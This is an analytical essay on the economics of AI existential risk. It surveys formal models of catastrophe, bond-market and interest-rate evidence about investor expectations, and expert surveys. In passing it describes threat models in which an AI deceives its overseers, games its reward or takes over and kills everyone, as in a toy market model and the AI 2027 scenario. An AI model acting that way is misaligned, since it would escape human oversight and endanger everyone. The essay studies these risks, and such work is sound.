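Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that comforting. He considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work:

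- **Things rarely kill humanity.** No major invention has done so, but Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The base rate is near 0% or near 100%, depending on the comparison.
- **Extinction is one scenario among many.** The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead. Listing a hundred possibilities does not give each a 1% chance, because they are not equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by making the list longer.
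- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He added that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance. This has the same problem he found in the second argument, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and "AI kills everyone" can be counted as one of two outcomes or one of a hundred. His main point still holds, because ignorance doesn't support a low number any better than it supports 50%.

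Cowen has a better argument, in a passage that Alexander does not quote. He expects the decades-long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end whatever anyone decides about AI, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option. If America held back, it might face a Chinese version of the alignment problem, and it would lose AI's help with other dangers. He sees no prospect of an international agreement. On this reading, he is comparing two gambles. If going ahead and holding back each carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the risks would cancel out and the choice would depend on the benefits of AI. Nordhaus's point about asteroids follows the same logic, because a risk matters to a decision only if the decision changes the risk.

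This is a reasonable defence, but it assumes that holding back would not make catastrophe much less likely. That is a forecast about AI, China and diplomacy, and Cowen says that nobody can make such forecasts. The defence also leaves out the middle options. For example, the regulator who requires approval gives up $40 million a year and still gets most of the benefit. Cowen's argument is strongest against a national halt that other countries would ignore, and much weaker against precautions that cause little delay.

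Cowen compares whole eras, so his argument isn't marginal either. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), his latest monograph ends with a chapter on why marginalism will dwindle.

### Whether training creates an opponent

Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment, argues in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to giving an AI good values, because there is usually no opponent. An attacker studies a defence and looks for a way around it, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters to improve a score and does not react to the developers' plans. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an opponent and would call for security thinking, but he wants developers to concentrate on not creating one. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with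 good values. At the time, he put the chance of doom at around 5%.

One commenter objected to Pope that training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, so developers have to think about what the search might find. Yudkowsky's dialogue had made a similar point in 2017, that "optimization" matters more than having an adversary. Nobody was working against the designers of the agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes. The search found a flaw in the reward because exploiting it raised the agent's score.

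Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding bad actions. He concedes that this is hard, since developers often use learned reward functions they don't fully understand, but he doesn't think it requires an entirely new approach to AI. The commenter doubts that this would be enough, because goal misgeneralisation could occur even if developers rewarded only good actions.

Both sides are partly right, because training tends to exploit flaws that raise the score, much as an attacker would, but hits flaws that don't affect the score only by chance, as random inputs might hit a bug. Security thinking is therefore a good guide to designing rewards and to handling an AI that may already have the wrong goals. It is a worse guide to what training will do elsewhere. Once a company releases the AI, though, it faces actual opponents, because some users will try to get around the safeguards.

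## The demand for a formal model of AI catastrophe, and the models offered

Pope and his critics argue almost entirely in words, as do most people who debate AI risk. Tyler Cowen argues for going ahead with AI on the grounds that nobody can foresee the outcome. In 2023 he asked people who predict catastrophe for a mathematical model.

### What Cowen asked for

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, excerpts his appearance on the podcast EconTalk. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a model of "how the world is supposed to end", and that as far as he could tell nobody had produced one in 20 years. His standard was the work on COVID and climate change, where people can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and test them against data. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, repeated the show's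 description, in which he also finds the worriers too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. *Where's the foom?*, another forum post, quotes his more specific written request for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" that points to a fairly high risk.

He does not seem to assume that AI will stay weak. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he is one of hundreds of people who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

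Economists use a model to find out whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and which assumption a critic has to reject. In the simplest model of an epidemic, if each early case infects two other people and nobody changes their behaviour, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease. Anyone who doubts the 80% figure has to dispute one of those two assumptions. When people changed their behaviour in 2020, modellers could see which assumption had failed.

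### Events without a data series

Some replies rejected the demand for a formal model. One asked how anybody ten million years ago could have modelled the rise of humans. Our ancestors lived in Africa, ground sloths lived in the Americas, and a sloth would have won a fight between them. Sloth deaths showed no worrying trend. To predict the danger to sloths, a forecaster would have had to imagine weapons, and Cowen would presumably have called that a story rather than a model.

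So a real danger can arrive before there is data on it, and the lack of a tested model is not evidence of safety. The example gives less support to any particular warning, since a storyteller of that era could have invented a thousand future rulers of the Earth and been wrong about nearly all of them. It also justifies only the lack of testing, because a forecaster with no data can still write down what each step assumes.

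One commenter on Cowen's challenge thought any mathematics at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", a phrase close to the title of Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture on false precision in economics.

*Where's the foom?* cites precedents from physics. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they later calculated whether the Large Hadron Collider might make dangerous black holes. They had equations for the relevant reactions. A commenter objected that no general science of intelligence exists to supply equivalent equations. Even equations don't guarantee a correct prediction. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, assumed that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to the blast, and the yield was two and a half times what they had predicted.

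People answered the written request with three papers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describe technical difficulties without calculating a risk. The third, Carlsmith's report, calculates one. Someone also built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. The builder said Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

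### Multiplying probabilities

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. His original figures multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risk) built a larger map of the same kind. Some of its inputs, such as forecasts of computing power, could come from more detailed models, but others, such as whether a misaligned AI could do irreparable damage, have to come from expert judgment. One defender of this method compared it to studying a possible war over Taiwan, for which analysts run war games and consult specialists rather than solve equations. Another participant predicted that Cowen would still find the step from misalignment to catastrophe too vague, because an economist would want to see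 the incentives of the AI companies, the AIs, the regulators and the thieves.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which people might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or governments might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. (The three philosophers look thousands of years ahead, and count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as destruction.)

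Take someone who gives these safeguards a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working, each on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

That is about 22%. Someone who gave every safeguard a 90% chance of working would get 0.01%, and someone who gave each 10% would get 66%. The caption to their table mistakenly multiplies the chances of survival, which would give 0.4% instead of 22%. Any reader can catch this mistake because the calculation is explicit.

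Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to justify a probability of catastrophe below 5%. To get down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that a scientific barrier or a ban will hold has to be 75% sure that harmless goals or oversight would protect people if it doesn't. The chance that oversight works is probably the hardest input to estimate, because an AI that fooled its trainers may fool its overseers too. If that reduces the chance from the example's 40% to 10%, the total probability of catastrophe rises from 22% to 32%.

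The structure of such an argument also affects the estimate. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* adds up the probabilities of separate paths to survival and assigns the remainder to catastrophe. Carlsmith does the reverse, counting anything that breaks his chain as survival. An author who forgets a possibility will therefore tend to overstate the risk with the first structure and understate it with the second. The peer-reviewed argument in the title describes what an advanced agent would do under certain assumptions, and the author citing it supplied the probabilities separately.

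### A market where one trader can kill the others

In 2024 an AI safety researcher answered Cowen with a model based on the standard economic theory of exchange, in which consumers own different goods and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. One of the consumers is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everybody else before trading starts and take what they own.

Suppose the AI owns 60 units of energy and 40 of metal, people own 40 of energy and 60 of metal, and each side's utility is the square root of the product of its energy and metal.

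| The AI's choice | Energy | Metal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to itself | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| Trade | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Kill everyone and take their goods | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The general result is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and no equilibrium gives it higher utility.

The researcher admitted that adding the option felt almost like cheating. The point was to make sceptics say which assumption they reject. Sceptics might think that AI will be unable to kill everyone, that developers will give it goals that rule out doing so, or that AI systems will not maximise a utility function. Each of these positions is respectable but needs its own argument.

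The model leaves out production, and a commenter wanted the AI to take into account what living people could make for it. Suppose each side in the example receives its goods again every year, but the people's share stops if they die. By killing them, the AI would gain 50 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year. It would spare them only if it discounted the future by less than 2% a year and could not run their mines and power stations itself.

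Ely and Szentes's equilibrium model of self-copying machines is closer to a model of "how the world is supposed to end", because in it human consumption falls to zero even if no machine uses violence.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, whose equation for the production of ideas underlies most models of automated research, was already working on a model of extinction risk when Cowen made his challenge. He presented it on 26 May 2023, the same month Cowen posted about the podcast. According to the summary in Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2023), the solution "requires calibrating the existential risk", so Jones took the risk as an input and did not try to derive it.

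Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. Running it for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, so v is currently about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, people should keep the AI running until v reaches 10.

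How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, then

v(c) = 6 + log c

and v reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption 55 times as high as today's. Getting there takes 40 years of 10% growth, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

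With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and

v(c) = 7c − 1

Now v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should switch the AI off after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch it on under either assumption, because the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, which exceeds the 10% benefit. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

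His second model doesn't need a value. It treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI, and works out the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

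When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever. Jones gets half of that because people would have grown richer anyway. Extra years of life make so much difference because they do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If births stay constant and everyone lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that.

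Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the planner. One reader in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* complained that Jones ignores the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. Jones concedes part of this. His planner is indifferent between a tenth of the population dying and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, which he notes goes against many people's instincts. He also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer, which could be better than adopting it now or giving it up.

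### Spending on safety and slowing adoption

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million random combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them it is zero. Jones places no value on future generations in either calculation.

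The main result does not seem to fit its inputs. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years count, the formula gives optimal spending of zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so his case for heavy spending may still hold, but it would then depend on the kind of expert guess that Cowen wanted a model to replace.

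Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Ruan summarises their result as a case for gradual adoption when the harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear all of them. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if safe, but has a 20% chance of doing 300 of permanent damage. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Trying it in a tenth of the economy first might lose 5 in delayed benefits but limit the damage to 30, which makes the trial worth 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 30 = 70. This is a good argument about accidents and misuse that leave people able to learn from them, but it is weaker for a catastrophe that gives no warning on a small scale, because the trial would show no harm.

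As Jones describes their work, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety, so it might be best to grow through it quickly. If the danger is 0.5% a year and lasts until incomes have quadrupled, then at 1% growth it lasts about 140 years and humanity has a 50% chance of getting through. At 2% growth it lasts 70 years and the chance is 70%. However, if the danger comes from inventing each new technology rather than from living with it, which seems closer to the case for AI that might escape control, faster growth only brings the same dangers closer together.

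Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw on more of the AI safety literature than the other economists do. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Output could then grow as fast as computing hardware has historically, at 20–30% a year. In the best case, the AI uses this growth for people's benefit. In the others, a misaligned AI takes over and people die out, at once or later, for instance when the AI gains some new ability. With a realistic aversion to risk, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. Only utility with no upper limit, as in Jones's log case, can make the gamble attractive, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

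They argue for the takeover itself in prose, drawing on instrumental convergence and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They add that one system may come to dominate the rest because software can copy itself onto all the available hardware. The welfare calculations do not address Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence.

### Where the probability comes from

| Model | What it works out | Source of the probability of catastrophe |
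|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, MTAIR, Cappelen and colleagues | The total risk implied by several smaller estimates | Judgment, one step at a time |
| The market with a lethal AI | What the AI would prefer | None, because the AI is assumed able to kill everyone |
| Ely and Szentes | Which machines take over production | None, because the takeover follows from how the machines copy themselves |
| Jones on growth | How long to run AI, and the highest risk worth taking | Made up in the first model, not needed in the second |
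| Jones on spending | The best safety budget | Assumed, 1% in the main case |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The best speed of adoption | An initial belief, revised with experience |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Whether to speed up growth | An assumed relation between consumption, safety spending and risk |
| Growiec and Prettner | The value of avoiding extinction | Supplied from outside |

None of these models derives a probability of catastrophe from measured facts about AI, so on a strict reading nobody has given Cowen what he asked for. His own examples would not meet that standard either. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a virus is and put that into their model, which does not derive it. The corresponding measurements for AI would include how often training produces the wrong goal and how well an AI can hide that goal from its overseers. Without them, more elaborate equations would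 not help much.

Under the economists' models, sceptics also have to justify a low estimate of the risk. With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, Jones's planner turns down 10% growth if the risk is above 4.9%. Anyone with these fairly ordinary preferences who wants to go ahead needs a reason to think the risk is lower than that, and sceptics have no better data than worriers. This work also gives little sign that economics trains people to dismiss extinction. Given a risk of a few per cent, economists' usual assumptions tend to imply caution, and the remaining disagreement is about whether a risk of that size is believable.

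### Whether AI 2027 needed referees

At least one refereed paper now exists, because *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), which presents a growth model, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. But *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of an AI catastrophe, did not go through a journal. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. That June a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model used to forecast its dates. Cowen called the critique excellent, linked to it under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", and took it as a reason the forecast should have gone to a journal.

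Among other things, titotal criticized a curve for the length of tasks that AI can complete, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take 6 / 0.1 = 60 months in total. The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length within five years, whether AI starts from tasks that take people a second or a day.

People who disagreed with Cowen argued that AI moves too fast for journals, and that the quality of a public critique is an odd reason to want private ones. Jones's growth model took about a year to go from working paper to publication. At that speed, *AI 2027* would have come out in the spring of 2026, after more than a third of the period it covers had passed.

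A defender of peer review answered that an independent editor would have chosen anonymous referees, whom Kokotajlo's team would have had to satisfy before publication. As it was, the team accepted only some of titotal's points. Far fewer people will read the critique than the forecast, and most readers who see pages of technical appendices will assume somebody has checked them.

This seems right, and it need not have taken any extra time. Economists usually circulate a draft and also submit it to a journal. The National Bureau of Economic Research released Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* in 2023 with a notice that it had not been peer-reviewed, and referees reviewed it later. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could have done the same with their timeline model. Referees might well have objected to the curve, though they would have had less to check in the takeover, which *AI 2027* tells as a story.

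## What bond markets and interest rates show about expectations

Nobody has derived the risk of an AI catastrophe from data, so some economists have used market prices to infer what investors expect. Unlike survey respondents, lenders can lose a lot of money if they are wrong about the next thirty years. The most important price here is the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate on a long-term loan minus inflation.

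### Why expecting wealth or death should raise rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. Fewer people then want to lend, so real interest rates should rise.

Suppose somebody can spend a dollar today, or lend it at a real rate r and spend 1 + r dollars next year. Next year's dollar is worth less to them for three reasons. They are impatient, which reduces its value by a fraction ρ. Humanity might be extinct by then, with probability δ. They also expect their consumption to grow by g, and extra consumption matters less to people who already have more. As in Jones's models, γ measures how quickly it loses its value. Lending is just worthwhile when the interest makes up for all three:

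1 = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ)

When the numbers are small, this is approximately

r = ρ + δ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, expected growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone came to expect 10% growth, they would want to borrow against their future income, and hardly anyone would lend at 3%. The rate would have to rise to 11% before people were content to consume only what the economy produces today. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 12%.

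| Expected growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0 | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 1% | 12% | 22% |
| 2% | 8% | 11% | 13% |

When γ is 1, the second and fourth rows have the same rate, so it is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

These examples assume that investors are sure of what is coming, and rates respond much less to a modest probability. If there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead before a 30-year bond matures, the bond should lose 10% of its price. Over thirty years, that adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. In general the addition is −ln(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability and T is the number of years:

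| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 33% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The same limit applies to growth, since even unlimited wealth can at most make the bond worthless to its owner. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but they do little to show that investors give it less than a 10% chance.

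### Growth and interest rates in the past

Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between economic growth and real interest rates. Many used short-term rates or had to estimate expected inflation. Chow and colleagues use inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are already real. They compare these yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and find that higher yields came before higher growth.

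Chow and colleagues call this result suggestive because the periods overlap. Their American yields start in 1999 and their data end in 2022, so they have at most four American observations at the 20-year horizon, and these share most of their years. Their other tests are more convincing. Real rates tended to rise when forecasters raised their long-run growth forecasts, and when new patents gave people reason to expect more growth. They also got similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries over about thirty years.

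This is reasonable support for the direction of the effect over long periods. (Over a few years the effect can reverse, because high interest rates slow the economy.) But the evidence all comes from economies with ordinary growth, so it is an unreliable guide to growth of 10% a year, let alone the explosive growth of 30% a year that they use to define transformative AI. For the extinction term, they have to rely on studies of how people's saving responds to the risk of death.

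### Real rates in late 2026

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted their argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen a good deal since. The real yield on 30-year US bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to about 2.9% in July 2026, according to Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the German finance site Aktiencheck. The US Treasury sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 1.843% in November 2025, according to Enna (2025), in *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*. On 19 November 2026 it sold them at 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen*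 (2026), also from Aktiencheck, describes as the highest real yield at such an auction since July 2002.

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the equation gives a rate of 3.19% for 2.2% growth and no risk of extinction. It gives the same rate for 2% growth and a 5.5% chance of extinction by 2056. The 10-year yield rose by 1.06 points between the two auctions, which is almost exactly what a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would add.

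That rise also has more ordinary explanations, including Federal Reserve policy. In four trading days in November, the 10-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% as traders prepared for higher official rates, according to another Aktiencheck article, *US-Anleihen* (2026). Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) also points to the more than $40 trillion of government debt and to who owns it. Private investors, who are more sensitive to price than central banks, now hold about 75% of the debt, up from roughly 50% a decade ago.

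AI can also raise rates through borrowing. Five large technology companies together issued an average of less than $30 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, but more than $200 billion in the first part of 2026, according to The New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields*. Cowen had predicted that an AI boom would create so much demand for capital that real rates would rise. Such borrowing requires companies to expect profits from data centres, which is a much weaker belief than expecting the whole economy to grow at 10%.

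Analysts at the bank ING have tried to separate these causes. Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge* reports that they attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to expectations of higher productivity and growth. If the same fractions applied to the rise between the two auctions, AI-related growth expectations would explain about 0.15 points of it. With γ at 1, that would mean investors expect growth to be 0.15 percentage points a year higher, which is about twice the effect in Acemoglu's draft but far too small to count as transformative. The estimate depends on ING's model, but it fits with Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), in which Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet visible in interest rates.

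Debt and central banks can move real interest rates by a percentage point or two, which is enough to hide a belief that explosive growth has a small probability, but not a confident forecast of it. These effects therefore don't support the view that investors expect explosive growth.

### Bond yields around AI releases

One way to separate the effect of AI from other causes is to look at how markets react to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around the release of major AI models. Their first version covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, and includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

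They measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, and repeated this with 30 days on each side. To estimate how often chance would produce such changes, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as there were real releases.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the equation suggests that they should rise if investors learn that AI is advancing quickly. Andrews and Farboodi split the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, changed around them. For 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved closer, and the fall in yields was concentrated around these. For the other 13, the date moved further away and yields did not change significantly.

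The evidence for a fall is fairly good in the shorter window. Chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. In the longer window that probability is 13%, though it is 4% for the 17 good-news releases alone. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so a typical trading day that year lies inside about four of the longer windows, and the regression can separate the releases only by assuming that their effects add up. Other news could also have affected the results, since GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But the fall does not depend on that release, and its direction stays the same when Andrews and Farboodi drop any three dates.

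The fall is harder to explain. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its own question "No", which fits the standard model if investors lowered their growth forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with γ at 2, each release reduced either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in probability add up to 2.9 points, so investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. That implies about a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years, which is very hard to believe,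 and Andrews and Farboodi say that the model's assumptions are implausible.

They also test whether a change in the chance of extinction could alone explain the movement in bond prices. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day are both useless if everyone is dead by then. If only the chance of extinction had changed, the two prices would have moved in the same proportion. Prices at longer maturities did not, so something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

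Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer. The g in the equation is then the growth of the bond buyers' consumption. If they expect it to shrink by 2% a year, the equation gives a real rate of −1%, however fast the economy grows. An earlier model by Maresca has the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they will control, and interest rates rise before the AI arrives.

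The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* disputes that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, the piece argues that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

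A later study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible explanation is that investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely, but the pattern might also be a coincidence in a small sample. In one week in October 2026, bad news about AI companies lowered yields, as good news about AI models had. The Nasdaq 100 fell 5.5% and 10-year yields fell 0.17 percentage points, according to The Business Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wakeup call as AI trade wobbles* (2026).

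If AI progress can push yields either way, then low rates in 2023 were weaker evidence of long timelines than they seemed. Chow and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the original result holds in several kinds of model, including some in which people cannot insure against every risk. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as that AI might create new goods worth saving for. This exception is one way to develop the objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that economic growth "is not really one thing".

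### Traders who cannot collect

The most common objection to using markets this way is that traders who expect extinction can bet against long-term bonds, but if they are right, they won't be able to collect or spend their winnings.

Chow and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on anyone winning such a bet, because rates rise when people stop saving. A trader could also profit early if others came to share the fear, since a rise in the yield on a 30-year bond from 3% to 4% lowers its price by about 26%. But the trader profits only if opinion changes well before the catastrophe, and on Yudkowsky's view there may be little warning. Much of the money in bonds also belongs to pension funds and insurers, which have to meet their obligations and so cannot respond to the fear by spending the money.

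Investors may not have thought much about the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* told bond investors not to worry about that risk, because inflation and government borrowing were more pressing. The question had therefore reached the bond market by then, but the article did not carefully estimate the risk. Chow and colleagues allow for the possibility that investors have overlooked it, since market error was one of their two original explanations for low rates.

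Others look for the signal in the shares of AI companies, which have risen enormously. Chow and colleagues reply that share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and faster growth raises both future dividends and the interest rate investors use to discount them. For a share whose dividend grows with the economy, the price is

dividend / (r − g)

With ρ at 1%, no extinction risk and a dividend of $1, the price is $100 at both 2% and 10% growth if γ is 1. If γ is 2, the price falls from $33 at 2% growth to $9 at 10%. An AI company's stock could still do well if the company took a larger share of the economy, but that would show only that investors expect the company to make money. The S&P 500 index and the stock of the chipmaker Nvidia did not move much more around the releases than around random dates.

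Even a clear signal would show only what investors believe, weighted by how much money they have. In August 2020 they bought 30-year US bonds at a yield of 1.4%, and six years later those bonds were worth about 48 cents on the dollar, according to Richter. Investors who make such mistakes lose money and have less to invest next time than those who avoid them.

With extinction risk, the investor with the more accurate belief ends up poorer. Suppose the risk really is 1% a year, and one investor believes this while another ignores it. The believer saves less, so in every year that people survive, the investor who ignored the risk is richer and has more influence on the price.

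## Surveys comparing economists with AI specialists

Unlike bond prices, surveys can show what each profession expects. In the most detailed survey so far, Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI specialists have similar expectations for the next few decades. The two groups differ most when they are asked to assume very fast AI progress.

### Three versions of 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 studied AI policy, mostly at think tanks. All the participants gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030:

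- If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- If progress is moderate, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do.
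- If progress is rapid, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

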